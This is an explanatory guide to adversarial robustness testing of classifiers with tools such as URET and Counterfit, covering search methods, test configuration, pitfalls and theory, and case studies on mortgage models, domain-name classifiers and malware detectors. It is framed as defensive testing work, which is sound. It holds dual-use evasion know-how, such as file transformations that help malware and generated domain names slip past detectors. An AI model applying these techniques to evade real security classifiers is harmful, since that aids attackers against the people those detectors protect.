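Beam search can discard the first step of a good path because that step scores badly on its own. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts such steps. It keeps one current input, applies a random number of random transformations to it, and scores the result. It then either switches to the new input or keeps the current one, depending on the two scores and on a number called the temperature, which falls as the search goes on.

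The usual form of the method always accepts an improvement, and accepts a result that is worse by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is the temperature. A fall of 0.2 in the score has an 82% chance of acceptance when T is 1 and a 14% chance when T is 0.1. Because the temperature is lowered during the search, the search explores widely at first and accepts fewer worse results later.

URET allows simulated annealing only with random ranking. Scoring a result by classifier loss takes one query, but the tester limits the time spent on each input (one second in the mortgage and domain tests) rather than the number of queries. A slow model therefore gets fewer attempts than a fast one and may appear harder to fool for that reason alone.

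The time limit is not exact either. According to PyPI, URET first searches for suitable settings, which may take longer than the limit. Eykholt and colleagues also note that allowing more transformations without more time can lower the success rate, because the same number of random attempts has to cover a larger space. The method does not prioritize short paths, so it may return an input with several changes when one would have been enough.

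### Keeping every candidate valid

These searches have no built-in rules for what makes a mortgage application or domain name valid, so the first safeguard is to limit the transformations to permitted changes. A transformation for a category, for example, chooses from values the tester has listed. For domain names, Eykholt and colleagues wrote a function that separates the ending, such as .com, so that URET cannot change it.

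The tester can also limit how far a value may change. For a decimal number, the limit could be a range or a norm like those used for images. For text, it could be an edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two strings. The paper's domain-name example allows up to three changes and the deletion of at most half the characters.

Rules that link columns need a dependency function, which URET calls after a transformation to recalculate the dependent column and return the corrected input. The earlier financial record had savings of 40, spending of 60 and a total of 100. The model scored it as 2 × savings + spending − total and approved scores of at least 50. If the search raises savings to 45 and leaves the total at 100, the score is 50 and the record appears to succeed. The dependency function changes the total to 105, which lowers the score to 45, so the search continues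 from a valid record that the model still rejects. If the total were corrected only at the end, the search would already have stopped at the false success.

Correcting an input to satisfy one rule can break another. In the same example, each column could change by at most 5. If savings and spending both rise by 5, the function raises the total by 10, which is over its limit. A tester who wants the limit to also apply to calculated columns needs to check it after the correction. Looser rules, such as the link between income and other financial indicators, are harder to write as functions because they do not specify which value to change or what to change it to.

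### What carries over to a new type of input

A tester who moves from mortgages to domain names uses the same search code. The tester chooses new transformations and search limits, mostly in a configuration file, and supplies a new feature extractor. Kulynych and colleagues point out that the graph does not depend on the model under attack or on what the attacker knows about it. Eykholt and colleagues could therefore use the same seven columns to attack five different mortgage models.

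Knowledge of which changes are possible for one kind of input does not carry over to another. For executable files, Eykholt and colleagues took their transformations, such as renaming a section or adding an import, from an earlier attack made for malware. URET supplied a general way to combine changes that specialists had already worked out. The validity of its results also depends on the tester's rules, and a search for the highest score tends to find gaps in those rules because an impossible input is often the easiest one to misclassify.

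This choice matters for the mortgage data because three of the seven columns are age, gender and race. Applicants cannot change their age, so a decision that flips when only the age changes may be evidence of discrimination, but it is not an attack they could carry out. Leaving out those three columns reduces the number of single changes to an application from 22 to 14, and the number of different applications within two changes from 207 to 74. A bank that wants to know what applicants could exploit should search the smaller set, and may also have to leave out the underwriter column if applicants cannot influence it.

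## Configuring a test

A tester makes many choices before starting URET, including which columns an attack may change. Most of these choices go into a configuration file, so the tester can repeat the test later or adapt it to another model. The domain-name test by Eykholt and colleagues is a good first example because a domain name is a single piece of text and the test's configuration file is short.

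### The domain-name test, setting by setting

The table lists the main settings. The tester also writes some code to load the model and supply its feature extractor.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Transformer | One, for text |
| Edit actions | Insert, substitute or delete a letter or digit |
| Limits | Three edits in total, and deletion of at most half the original characters |
| Input processor | A function that protects the ending, such as .com |
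| Prediction function | `predict` |
| Scoring | Classifier loss |
| Ranking | Brute force |
| Beam width | 3 |
| Depth | 3 |

A transformer contains the permitted changes for one type of data. This one cannot insert hyphens, although the number of dashes is one of the classifier's 20 features, so the search will miss any weakness that depends on adding a hyphen. Deletion can also produce invalid domain names. Removing the first character of a-bank.com leaves -bank.com, and a domain name cannot begin with a hyphen. As TextAttack's *The importance of constraints* points out, an attack that looks powerful may only be producing nonsense.

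The limit of three edits is loose for lfjx, since the search can replace all but one of its characters, but strict for a thirty-character name. The limit on deletions scales with the name's length, but still allows lfjx to be cut to two characters. Eykholt and colleagues assume that names have at least three characters when they estimate how many exist, so a tester who follows them should add that minimum as a constraint.

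A limit set as a percentage of a feature's current value prevents any change to a feature that starts at zero. In a separate test, Eykholt and colleagues changed the classifier's numerical features directly, each by at most 30% of its current value. The name lfjx has no dashes, so the search could never add one under this rule. In another test, they set the limit at 30% of the feature's maximum value, which avoids the problem.

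URET calls the input processor before and after changing a name, so the processor can set the ending aside and then put it back. Without this step, the search could turn .com into .cpm, which does not exist. A processor that splits the name at the last dot would protect .com but would still let the search edit the .co in .co.uk. If the processor does not restore the ending, the classifier may receive names unlike any in its training data.

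The test must use the same feature extractor as the classifier does in practice, including any rescaling of the numbers. Suppose the real system divides each name's length by 63 and the test version does not. For a four-character name, the network then receives 4 instead of 0.06, and it may give almost the same answer for every name. If so, no edit would change that answer, and the attack would fail for a reason unrelated to robustness.

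The prediction function is easy to get wrong because its default name, `predict`, does different things in different libraries. In Keras, it returns the network's output values, often probabilities. For a scikit-learn classifier, it returns only labels, so the tester has to specify `predict_proba` instead. With labels alone, beam search has no basis for choosing which names to keep. It would still find single edits that work, so the result could look plausible.

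The scoring choice also affects how long the test takes. With classifier loss, brute force took an average of 0.36 seconds per name, or about 12 minutes for 2,000 names. Brute force took 22.8 seconds per name when Eykholt and colleagues scored names by their distance from a target feature vector, or nearly 13 hours for all 2,000. A tester who can get probabilities from the model should normally start with classifier loss.

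The depth of 3 matches the limit of three edits. At a depth of 2, the search would never use the third edit. Raising the depth to 5 would have no effect unless the tester also raised the limit. The width mainly affects how much scoring the later rounds require. Starting from lfjx, doubling the width raises the maximum number of names scored from 2,916 to 5,508, which is less than double because the first round stays the same.

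### Moving to mortgages and executable files

For the mortgage models, Eykholt and colleagues replaced the text transformer with seven categorical transformers, one for each column the search could change. They also changed the beam width and depth, and turned on the `multi_feature_input` flag, which is off for domain names and indicates that the input combines several columns. Apart from loading the new models and data, they changed only the configuration.

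A short configuration file can omit an important rule about how columns relate. In the public mortgage data, the loan-limit column records whether the loan exceeds the maximum size for a standard "conforming" loan, so it depends on the amount borrowed. If a table also contains that amount, changing only the loan-limit column can make the application inconsistent. The tester would need a dependency function to keep the two columns in agreement.

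Executable files needed new code. Eykholt and colleagues wrote a transformer class with six kinds of change to a program's header or packaging:

- packing or unpacking the program (a packed program is compressed and restores itself when it runs)
- adding a section
- renaming a section
- adding an import
- removing debugging information
- appending data to the header.

A new class has to carry out each change and, where the options depend on the file, determine which changes are available. It may also need a function to enforce limits. If a change damages the program, the search may still count it as a success, because the classifier reads the file without running it. A tester should therefore run a sample of the altered files on an isolated machine before trusting the results.

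Data was another obstacle, because the EMBER dataset contains feature vectors rather than programs. Eykholt and colleagues used the file hashes in the dataset to obtain the original programs. Because malware is risky to handle, they trained their ranking model on 12 harmless programs. They describe switching between tasks as mostly a matter of small changes to configuration files, which is fair for the mortgage test but understates the work for executables. The public version of URET includes the transformer for executables, so later teams can build on it.

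### The shorter route in Counterfit

Counterfit requires much less configuration. Embrace the Red's *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI* describes a complete test that a security blogger ran in 2021. The blogger wanted a model that detects huskies in pictures to classify a plush rabbit as a husky.

1. Define the target. The blogger wrote a short Python class that gave the data type, the image size of 128 by 128 pixels with three colour channels, the two possible answers, and the range of pixel values. The class also loaded the model and 1,316 sample pictures and returned a score for each answer.
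2. Check a prediction. The model gave the rabbit a husky score of 0.02, so it was right before the attack.
3. Choose a compatible attack. The blogger picked HopSkipJump.
4. Run it. Counterfit saved the pictures from before and after the attack.

This was quick, but the set-up did not specify which changes to a picture were acceptable. The result was heavily distorted, and the blogger suggested trying other parameters. A person can see distortion in an image at once, but an impossible combination of values in a loan application is harder to spot.

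### Setting a search budget

A tester can estimate the total run time by multiplying the time per input by the number of inputs and models. Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *USENIX’23 Artifact Appendix*, give run times for repeating their mortgage tests, which covered five models with 2,000 applications each. They used a computer with eight processor cores, and the tests do not need a graphics card. The last column divides each total by 10,000.

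| Search | Total time | Average per application |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, random ranking | 25 minutes | 0.15 seconds |
| Beam search, lookup table (including its training) | 1 hour | 0.36 seconds |
| Beam search, brute force | 1.5 to 2 hours | 0.54 to 0.72 seconds |
| Simulated annealing, limit of one second | 2.5 to 3 hours | 0.9 to 1.1 seconds |

Annealing is the easiest to plan for because it takes about one second per application, so 10,000 applications take about 2 hours and 47 minutes. The average times for the other methods hide large differences between models. The brute-force search took 0.01 seconds per application on the decision tree and 1.46 seconds on the random forest. Based on the times in the original paper, the random forest and the neural network together accounted for about 97% of the brute-force search time. A short trial on each model therefore gives a better time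 estimate than a trial on only one.

Beam search stops as soon as it succeeds, so the trial should include some applications that resist the attack. For a mortgage application, the search scores 22 candidates if a single change works and up to 132 if the attack fails. Making a model more robust can therefore make the same test several times slower.

Remote models can make even a modest search impractical. If each query takes 50 milliseconds and the tester sends them one at a time, 2,916 queries take 146 seconds, and 2,000 names as short as lfjx could take up to 81 hours. The tester could test fewer names or search less for each one. Testing fewer names makes the result less precise. With a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for 2,000 names and 7 for 200. Searching less tends to lower the success rate, which makes the model look safer than it is. For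 a first estimate, testing fewer names is usually better.

In the blogger's session, Counterfit's defaults for HopSkipJump are 50 rounds, 100 queries for the first estimate of a direction, and a `max_eval` of 1,000. In ART, `max_eval` limits the queries for each estimate, not for the whole attack. The number of queries per estimate grows with the square root of the round number and reaches only about 707 in round 50, so the limit never takes effect. The estimates alone add up to about 24,000 queries per picture. A tester with a fixed allowance of queries should count them in the prediction function and stop the attack there when the allowance runs out.

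### Keeping two runs comparable

Organisations often repeat a test after changing a model. Microsoft recommends running Counterfit regularly to establish a baseline and measure progress. It also lets testers choose random attack parameters, which may uncover more weaknesses but makes two runs hard to compare unless the tester saves the parameters and reuses them. Several other things have to stay the same:

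- The inputs. In their paper, Eykholt and colleagues report testing 2,000 domain names on a classifier with 93% accuracy. The talk slides by Eykholt and colleagues give 10,000 names and 97%, so nobody should treat results from the two as one series.
- The random seed, which is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Random ranking, annealing and HopSkipJump all depend on it. Under a time limit, even the same seed can give different results on a faster computer, because the search gets further.
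- The transformations and constraints. Adding one permitted edit can raise the success rate without any change in the model.
- The search budget. In the mortgage tests, Eykholt and colleagues allowed annealing three changes per application but beam search only two, so part of any advantage for annealing may come from the looser limit.
- The versions of the attack and its libraries. The URET examples use Python 3.8 and older machine learning libraries, and Eykholt and colleagues link to the exact version of the code that outside reviewers checked. A lookup table or trained ranking model is also part of the attack, so the tester should record whether it was rebuilt for the new model.

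The slides show that each mortgage model correctly classified all of its test applications before the attack. This is sensible because URET looks for any change in the prediction, and changing a wrong prediction may correct it. But a retrained model will get a different set of applications right, so a tester comparing two versions should use the same applications for both, chosen from those that both classify correctly. The tester should also report ordinary accuracy separately, because a test limited to correctly classified applications doesn't measure it. The logistic regression model, for example, was right on only 69% of ordinary test data.

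Even with these precautions, Eykholt and colleagues expect results to vary slightly between runs. Repeating the test with several seeds shows how large that variation is. If the difference between two models is smaller than this variation, it is very weak evidence that one is more robust than the other.

### When a faulty set-up looks like a robust model

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the test never worked. Embrace the Red reports several faults in the tests themselves. Some images had the wrong dimensions, and Counterfit rearranged image arrays internally when it saved them. Its default array format also put the colour channels first, whereas the husky model required them last. Some of ART's attacks, including `threshold`, crashed, and the blogger had not found the cause.

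The wrong channel order can invalidate a test without causing an error. Arrays of 3 × 128 × 128 and 128 × 128 × 3 numbers both have 49,152 entries. The blogger's prediction function used a reshape command, which accepts any array with the right number of entries. If the channels arrived in the wrong order, the command would scramble the picture and pass it on. If the model then labeled every scrambled picture "not a husky", it would seem impossible to fool.

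Counting crashes as failed attacks distorts the results. If an attack runs on 100 inputs, crashes on 40, and fools the model on 30 of the others, its success rate is 50% among completed attacks but 30% among all inputs. The tester should report crashes separately and try to fix them, since the inputs that cause them may differ from the rest.

Automated checks can miss such problems too. Microsoft's test script for the satellite model runs HopSkipJump and waits for the word "success", which Counterfit prints even after a failed attack. The script can check that the software runs, but a company that copied it to monitor its own models would learn nothing about their robustness. The same code change renamed the command for setting parameters from `set` to `set_params`, but another of Microsoft's test scripts still uses `set`. If Counterfit rejects the old command, the attack runs with default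 settings instead of those in the script.

URET's mortgage examples come with saved adversarial examples, and a separate notebook calculates the success rates from them. A tester who edits the configuration but runs only that notebook will get IBM's old results. Generating new examples overwrites the saved ones by default, so anyone who wants to compare the two needs to copy the saved ones first.

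Before accepting a low attack success rate, a tester can run the unmodified inputs through the whole set-up and compare the accuracy with the model's known accuracy. A large gap points to a fault in the feature extractor, the array order or the labels. The tester can then replace the model with one that has an obvious weakness, such as a rule that flags every domain name without a vowel. Brute force tries every permitted single edit, including changing lfjx to lajx, which defeats the rule, so if the attack fails, the fault is in the set-up.

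## What theory says about the cost of generality

Even a correctly configured general framework may find fewer evasions than a tailored attack. A well-known theorem shows that no search method is best on every problem. It gives much less support than it appears to for the explanation that a method meant for every type of input must be outperformed on some of them.

### The no free lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, compared search methods over all possible problems at once. Take a finite set of inputs and a finite set of scores. A problem is any function f that gives each input a score, and a search method is a rule for picking the next untested input from the results so far. For any two methods a and b, any number of queries m, and any sequence d of m scores:

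Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Both sums run over every possible f, and P is the probability that the method's queries return exactly the scores in d. Any measure of success that depends only on these scores therefore has the same average over all f for both methods, even if one picks inputs at random. The theorem counts only distinct queries and does not account for computing time.

According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, any method that never repeats a query needs (N + 1) / (n + 1) queries on average in such a search, where n of the N inputs are what the searcher wants. In the mortgage test, 207 different applications lie within two changes of the original. If exactly one of them fooled the model, and it was equally likely to be any of them, every such method would need 104 queries on average.

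Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem implies that a search that beats random guessing on some problems must do worse than random guessing on others. This is true of both general frameworks and tailored attacks, which have the same average performance over all possible problems. Users of a tailored attack avoid its bad problems only because they never run it on them. The theorem doesn't show that testers run into bad problems more often when a framework handles more types of input, as the case against general frameworks assumes. The losses need not be serious either, since Wolpert and Macready point out that one method could beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose only narrowly on many.

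### Real classifiers are not arbitrary functions

Averaging over every f gives most of the weight to models whose scores follow no pattern. Igel and Toussaint explain that for a smaller set of equally likely functions, all methods perform equally only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any member's scores among the inputs always produces another function in the set.

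Suppose a mortgage model's scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, but no single change to an application moves the score by more than 0.3. Shuffling the scores could put 0.1 next to 0.9, which no such model produces, so the theorem doesn't apply to these models. This limit doesn't help if the model returns only labels, because every change of label is a jump from one extreme to the other. But the theorem doesn't apply to label-only models either if we rule out those with the greatest possible number of isolated misclassifications, such as a model whose label flips with every single change.

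*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) notes that a search also breaks the theorem's conditions if it returns to earlier inputs, as the beam search on mortgage applications does.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the uneven distribution of real problems doesn't by itself favour any method. A method does well when it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. Wolpert and Macready argue that the structure of those problems justifies a choice of method only if the designer knows that structure and builds it into the method.

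A good list of transformations can largely fit a general framework to a particular kind of input. The list limits the search to changes that make sense for that input and determines which inputs are neighbours. Beam search adds the assumption that changes that help individually also help in combination. If that holds for the model being tested, the framework suits it well, even though its developers wrote the search code for any input.

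The theorem would also rule out choosing an attack by its past results. Wolpert shows that, over all possible problems, picking the learning method with the worst results on held-out data works as often as picking the one with the best, though he adds that it is hard to imagine a scientist picking the worst. Anyone who trusts a benchmark assumes that future problems will resemble past ones. Under that assumption, whether general or tailored attacks work better is a question for experiment.

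### When an attack on a real object exists

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* describes more precisely what an attack needs to know about its input. Let z be the input object and T(z) the changed object. Pierazzi and colleagues turn their four constraints (available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing) into conditions on T. To preserve semantics, z and T(z) must give the same results on a set of automated tests, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs do the same thing. Robustness to preprocessing means that A(T(z)) = T(z) for every expected cleaning step A. This is stricter than an attacker needs, since the attack also works if cleaning changes the object but the result still fools the model.

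Obeying these constraints produces the side-effect features. If δ is the change that the attacker wants in the feature vector, the actual result is

φ(T(z)) = φ(z) + δ + η

where η contains the side effects. Suppose that an attacker wants to raise the share of vowels in lfjx from zero to 20%, and can only insert letters. Inserting an a gives lafjx, which has the right share. But the length also rises from 4 to 5 and the entropy from 2 to 2.32 bits, and either change may make the name look more suspicious.

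The paper proves two results about when an attack exists. One is a necessary condition, that some feature vector within the feature-space constraints fools the model. These constraints are the rules for real objects that a tester can express as limits on feature values. A failed run of HopSkipJump does not prove that no such vector exists. If a tester did prove it, then no valid object could fool the model either, provided that the limits are no stricter than the real rules.

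An attack certainly exists if the attacker can also produce every permitted feature vector exactly, with no side effects. Images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel independently. The seven mortgage columns would too, if every combination of values were a valid application. Then an attack on the vector is as good as an attack on the object, and a general tool loses little by working with numbers. Executable files don't meet the condition because changing them has side effects. When an attacker can control only some features exactly, Pierazzi and colleagues suggest limiting the search to those.

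Their own attack on Android malware shows how much knowledge a single transformation can contain. To add a feature found in harmless apps, it takes working code with that feature from one of them, collects the statements needed to set up the code's parameters, and inserts all of it into the malware. An earlier attack only added entries to the app's manifest, which lists things like the permissions it requests, so a cleaning step that looks for unused permissions could undo it. A general framework could use either transformation but could not have produced the better one.

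### A guarantee of the cheapest evasion

A general search can also offer something that many tailored attacks do not, which is proof that no cheaper evasion exists. Kulynych and colleagues obtain this proof with A* search. At each step, A* continues from the input with the lowest value of

cost so far + h

where h estimates the remaining cost of reaching a misclassified input. If h is never higher than the true remaining cost, the first misclassified input that A* selects is one of the cheapest in the graph. An estimate with this property is called admissible. Setting h to zero everywhere is also admissible, but the search, then known as uniform-cost search, usually has to explore far more inputs.

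To get a useful estimate, Kulynych and colleagues imagine an attacker who can change every number by any amount, and calculate the distance to the nearest point that the model misclassifies. A real attacker has fewer options and so pays at least as much. For a linear model with score w · x + b and a decision threshold of zero, the distance is

h = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖*

where ‖w‖* is the "dual" of the norm that measures the attacker's costs. If the cost is the sum of all changes (the L1 norm), the dual is simply the largest weight in the model.

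Suppose that a bot detector accepts an account when 2 × replies + age is at least 10. An account with 1 reply and an age of 1 scores 3, so the attacker has to add 7. Each step raises either replies or age by 1, and the best step, adding a reply, raises the score by 2. The estimate is therefore 7 / 2 = 3.5 steps, but the attacker needs 4 because it can't take half a step.

The guarantee holds only if the costs match the norm used for the estimate and the attacker has white-box access and a way to calculate a lower bound on the distance. This bound is easy to calculate for linear models but takes a lot of computation for most others. Even when these conditions hold, the result is guaranteed to have the lowest cost only among the changes in the graph, so a missing transformation could make a model look safer than it is.

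In a test on 41 bot accounts, the smallest evasion took 2.2 changes on average, and A* explored up to 32 times fewer inputs than uniform-cost search. Hill climbing, which doesn't guarantee the smallest evasion, still found one of that size for every account. When the attack also had to make the model at least 75% confident in its wrong answer, hill climbing needed at most 1.2 times the minimum number of changes. On this small linear problem, A* guaranteed that its evasions were the smallest possible, but they were hardly better than those from hill climbing.

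Estimates of the distance to misclassification are weaker when features are divided into categories. The bot detector has a separate entry for each category or range of values, set to 1 if the category or range applies and 0 otherwise, so moving to another category changes two entries. The table compares the size of one such change with the average estimated distance.

| Norm | Cost of one change | Average estimate |
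|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 2.18 |
| L2 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.059 |

The imaginary attacker can move a small fraction of the way into many categories at once, which is a very short distance under the L2 and L∞ norms. The resulting estimates of the remaining cost therefore add almost nothing to the cost so far, and Kulynych and colleagues found that A* then behaves much like uniform-cost search.

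Numbering the categories causes a worse problem. If moving a server to any other country costs 1, but the estimate is the distance between country codes, it may put the cost of moving from country 10 to country 20 at 10. That is too high, so the guarantee no longer holds. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that reliance on norms limits the method to numeric types such as whole numbers and yes-or-no values. That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the graph can contain any categories and the L1 estimate worked well with them here.

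Without white-box access, Kulynych and colleagues could not guarantee finding the smallest change that would fool a model. To disguise encrypted web traffic from a classifier that recognises which sites people visit, they used hill climbing guided by the classifier's confidence. The search succeeded on all 577 recordings and added an average of 12 dummy packets, though fewer might have been enough.

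### What it costs to lose gradients

A search without gradients usually needs more queries, and the increase depends on the number of values to adjust, called the dimension d. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, studied methods that compare the values of a function f at two nearby points. Such a method picks a random direction Z, moves a small distance u along it, and computes

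g = ((f(x + uZ) − f(x)) / u) × Z

The fraction is the slope in direction Z. On average, g is almost equal to the gradient, but a single g is very noisy. Its squared length can average about d times the gradient's, so the method has to take smaller steps. After k steps, its error bound is proportional to √(d/k), compared with √(1/k) for a method that has the gradient, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of d/ε² steps instead of 1/ε². Duchi and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can improve on this by more than a constant or logarithmic factor in the worst case.

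For a vector of 20 domain-name features, the penalty is a factor of about 20. For the pictures in *AutoZOOM* (2018), an attack on image classifiers, d is about 270,000. Measuring the slope for every pixel value separately would be impractical, because *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reports that a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. AutoZOOM instead uses one random direction per step until it fools the model, then uses more directions to make the change less visible.

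Better measurements don't remove the dependence on d. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012) gives a lower bound on the error with the same √(d/k) form, both for noisy values and for methods that learn only which of two points probably has the lower value. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that deterministic methods with exact values need about d² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce the error to the order of 1/√d. The formula d/ε² gives the same number of queries for that error.

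These are worst-case results for convex functions, which have no false low points where a search can get stuck. A neural network's loss is not convex, and an attack only has to cross the decision boundary rather than find the lowest point. HopSkipJump made good progress on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 queries, fewer than the 3,072 numbers in each image.

Knowledge of the input can also reduce the number of queries an attack needs. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2018) used prior knowledge of gradients to improve on an otherwise optimal way of estimating them. *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization* (2019) describes two examples of such knowledge: gradients at successive steps are similar, and so are nearby parts of an image. Neighbouring columns in a table have no such similarity, so an attack that relies on similarity between nearby parts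 is partly tailored to images.

The penalty is therefore smallest for short feature vectors, where gradients are often unavailable anyway. It is largest for images, where an organisation testing its own neural network can usually compute gradients.

### Five sources of loss

None of these papers breaks down the gap between general and tailored attacks by cause, but their results and the set-up faults described earlier suggest five separate ones.

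| Source of loss | Example | What better configuration can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker access | Running a label-only attack on a neural network whose gradients are available | Remove it, if the framework can use gradients |
| Poorer transformations | Adding manifest entries when an attacker could transplant working code | Remove it only if someone writes the missing transformations |
| Less informed search | Treating country codes as quantities | Reduce it through better scoring, ranking or search limits |
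| Effort spent on invalid inputs | Testing records whose totals are wrong | Remove most of it, if the framework can enforce the rules |
| Faulty implementation | An attack that crashes or scrambles its input | Correct wrong settings, but not errors in the code |

Weaker access to the model is often a choice. URET can search towards a target vector that a gradient attack has found, and ART includes gradient attacks. If the model is a set of decision trees, a tailored attack has no useful gradient either, so generality doesn't cause that limitation.

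A general-purpose framework's poorer transformations are its hardest weakness to fix through settings alone. Once a specialist has written the missing transformations, the framework contains much of what makes a tailored attack effective, but the organisation has paid for that work. It can still use the framework's search and reporting system for other models.

Adding constraints may lower the success rate, but the attack is no worse if the lost successes were invalid inputs. The search can use the queries it saves to test inputs that could exist. When the constraints are rules about plausibility, a person will usually still need to check a sample of the results.

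A comparison can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If a general search uses the tailored attack's transformations and constraints, with the same access and number of queries, and still succeeds less often, the remaining explanations are the search method and bugs in the code. If changing only the transformations closes the gap, the general tool needed better transformations rather than a better search algorithm.

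## One framework tested on tables, domain names and executable files

Eykholt and colleagues tested URET on mortgage applications, domain names and Windows programs, using the same search code each time. These three case studies, published in 2023, are the original evidence that one framework can attack very different types of input. The researchers measured how often URET succeeded and how long it took, but they didn't compare it with attacks built specifically for any of those types.

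### Mortgage applications

The mortgage data comes from 5,683 US institutions. Eykholt and colleagues attacked five classifiers that others had trained, using 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected applications for each. Beam search could make at most two changes to an application, and simulated annealing at most three. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the average time per application. The gradient-boosted classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

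| Model | Random ranking | Lookup table | Trained ranker | Brute force | Annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 38%, 0.001 s | 89%, 0.002 s | 81%, 0.018 s | 92%, 0.010 s | 97%, 1 s |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 14%, 0.003 s | 26%, 0.026 s | 52%, 0.058 s | 58%, 0.044 s | 57%, 1 s |
| Logistic regression | 34%, 0.002 s | 69%, 0.007 s | 88%, 0.020 s | 100%, 0.007 s | 100%, 1 s |
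| Random forest | 27%, 0.352 s | 70%, 1.177 s | 86%, 0.042 s | 100%, 1.462 s | 75%, 1 s |
| Neural network | 36%, 0.198 s | 94%, 0.369 s | 71%, 0.297 s | 100%, 0.724 s | 97%, 1 s |

Brute force fooled three of the models on every application, and it often did not need its second change. On the random forest, its successful attacks used 1.04 changes on average, so a single change was enough for 96% of the applications. The same calculation gives 80% for the decision tree and 53% for the gradient-boosted classifier. A tester could have found most of these evasions by trying only the 22 single changes. The results are therefore better evidence of the models' fragility than of the search's quality.

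On the random forest, the trained ranker was about 35 times faster than brute force and still succeeded on 86% of applications. On the decision tree, logistic regression and the gradient-boosted classifier, it was slower and less successful.

The difference comes from how long each target model takes to process a query. The ranker reduces the number of queries, but running its own neural network takes time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its predictions take 15 milliseconds and save 20 queries. If each query takes 50 milliseconds, those 20 queries would have taken 1,000 milliseconds. If each takes 0.1 milliseconds, they would have taken only 2, which is less than the time spent on predictions. A decision tree processes a query almost instantly, so the ranker could save little time.

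The trained ranker's time of 0.042 seconds on the random forest needs confirmation. Random ranking took 0.352 seconds on the same model, over eight times as long, even though it makes no predictions and was faster than the trained ranker on the other four models. Random ranking fails more often and so has to check more inputs, but it did so on all five models. Eykholt and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

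The table excludes training time, which could reverse the comparison. By the table's averages, brute force needed about 75 minutes for all 10,000 attacks and the trained ranker about 15. If training took more than an hour, brute force would have finished first and found more evasions.

Annealing matched or nearly matched brute force on four models and did better on the decision tree, perhaps because it could make an extra change. The random forest was slow to run, so annealing's one-second limit held its success rate to 75%. A bank that ran only this search would have concluded that the forest was much more robust than the neural network, although brute force fooled both every time.

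The gradient-boosted classifier was the hardest to fool in all five searches, and it was also the most accurate model, at 95%. The order of the other four models depended on the search. For example, the decision tree was the second hardest to fool by brute force but the easiest by random ranking, and the neural network was the second hardest for the trained ranker but the easiest for the lookup table. A search that needs little compute was therefore enough to identify the most robust of these five models, but not to rank the rest.

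The success rates also combine attacks that tried to turn rejections into approvals, which is what an applicant wants, with an equal number that tried to do the opposite. The 58% for the gradient-boosted classifier means that 1,160 of the 2,000 applications flipped. Those could include all 1,000 rejections or as few as 160, so the success rate on rejections, which is the one that matters to a fraud team, could be anywhere from 16% to 100%. The paper also doesn't break the results down by column, so readers can't tell how many decisions flipped because of age, gender or race.

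### Domain names

In the second study, Eykholt and colleagues attacked 1,000 generated and 1,000 ordinary domain names, making up to three single-character edits to each. They ran every search twice, first scoring each edited name by the classifier's loss, then by how closely the change in its features matched a target from projected gradient descent.

| Search | Scored by classifier loss | Scored against a feature target |
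|---|---|---|
| Beam search, brute force | 85%, 0.363 s | 56%, 22.835 s |
| Beam search, trained ranker | 70%, 0.400 s | 43%, 0.606 s |
| Simulated annealing | 62%, 1 s | 26%, 1 s |
| Beam search, lookup table | 45%, 0.277 s | 50%, 12.415 s |
| Beam search, random ranking | 23%, 0.093 s | 27%, 0.091 s |

With the classifier's loss, brute force again did best. It averaged 1.24 edits, which implies that one edit was enough for 65% to 75% of all the names. A malware author would care only about generated names that pass as ordinary ones. The overall success rate of 85% means that at least 700 of the 1,000 generated names did so.

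On domain names, the trained ranker was slower and less successful than brute force, and it used about twice as many edits. It had an unfair advantage because Eykholt and colleagues trained it on all the names in the test set, so its 70% success rate may overstate how well it would do on new names.

Guiding the search with feature targets made brute force about 63 times slower and cut its success rate by 29 percentage points. Eykholt and colleagues suspect some of the targets were impossible to reach. For example, projected gradient descent can produce a target with a name length of 4.6 characters, or one with more dashes, which URET's edits could not add. A search guided by such a target may use up its three edits getting closer to it without changing the prediction. Guiding the search with the classifier's loss avoids this problem because the loss is always computed on an actual name.

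This explanation is plausible, but the paper gives no count of unrealizable targets. The second test also limited the change in each feature to 30% of its maximum value, which could account for some of the drop from 85% to 56%.

Poor targets should also slow the search, since fewer attacks succeed early, but they probably explain only part of the increase. For a name as short as lfjx, a search that runs all three rounds scores at most nine times as many names as one that stops after the first. Unless the faster search often stopped partway through its first round, something else must also have slowed the second search. The most likely cause is the scoring itself, because random ranking took about 0.09 seconds in both tests.

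The trained ranker is most useful when scoring is slow. It took 0.6 seconds per name, compared with 22.8 for brute force, but its success rate was 13 percentage points lower. A tester with thousands of names might accept the lower success rate to save time if the classifier's loss were unavailable.

In an appendix, Eykholt and colleagues change 13 of the 20 features directly instead of editing letters. Each feature can change by up to 30% of its current value. Brute force succeeded on 65% of the names, in 0.8 seconds each. The success rate was higher, at 85%, when it edited real names, probably because three edits to a short name can change a feature by much more than 30%.

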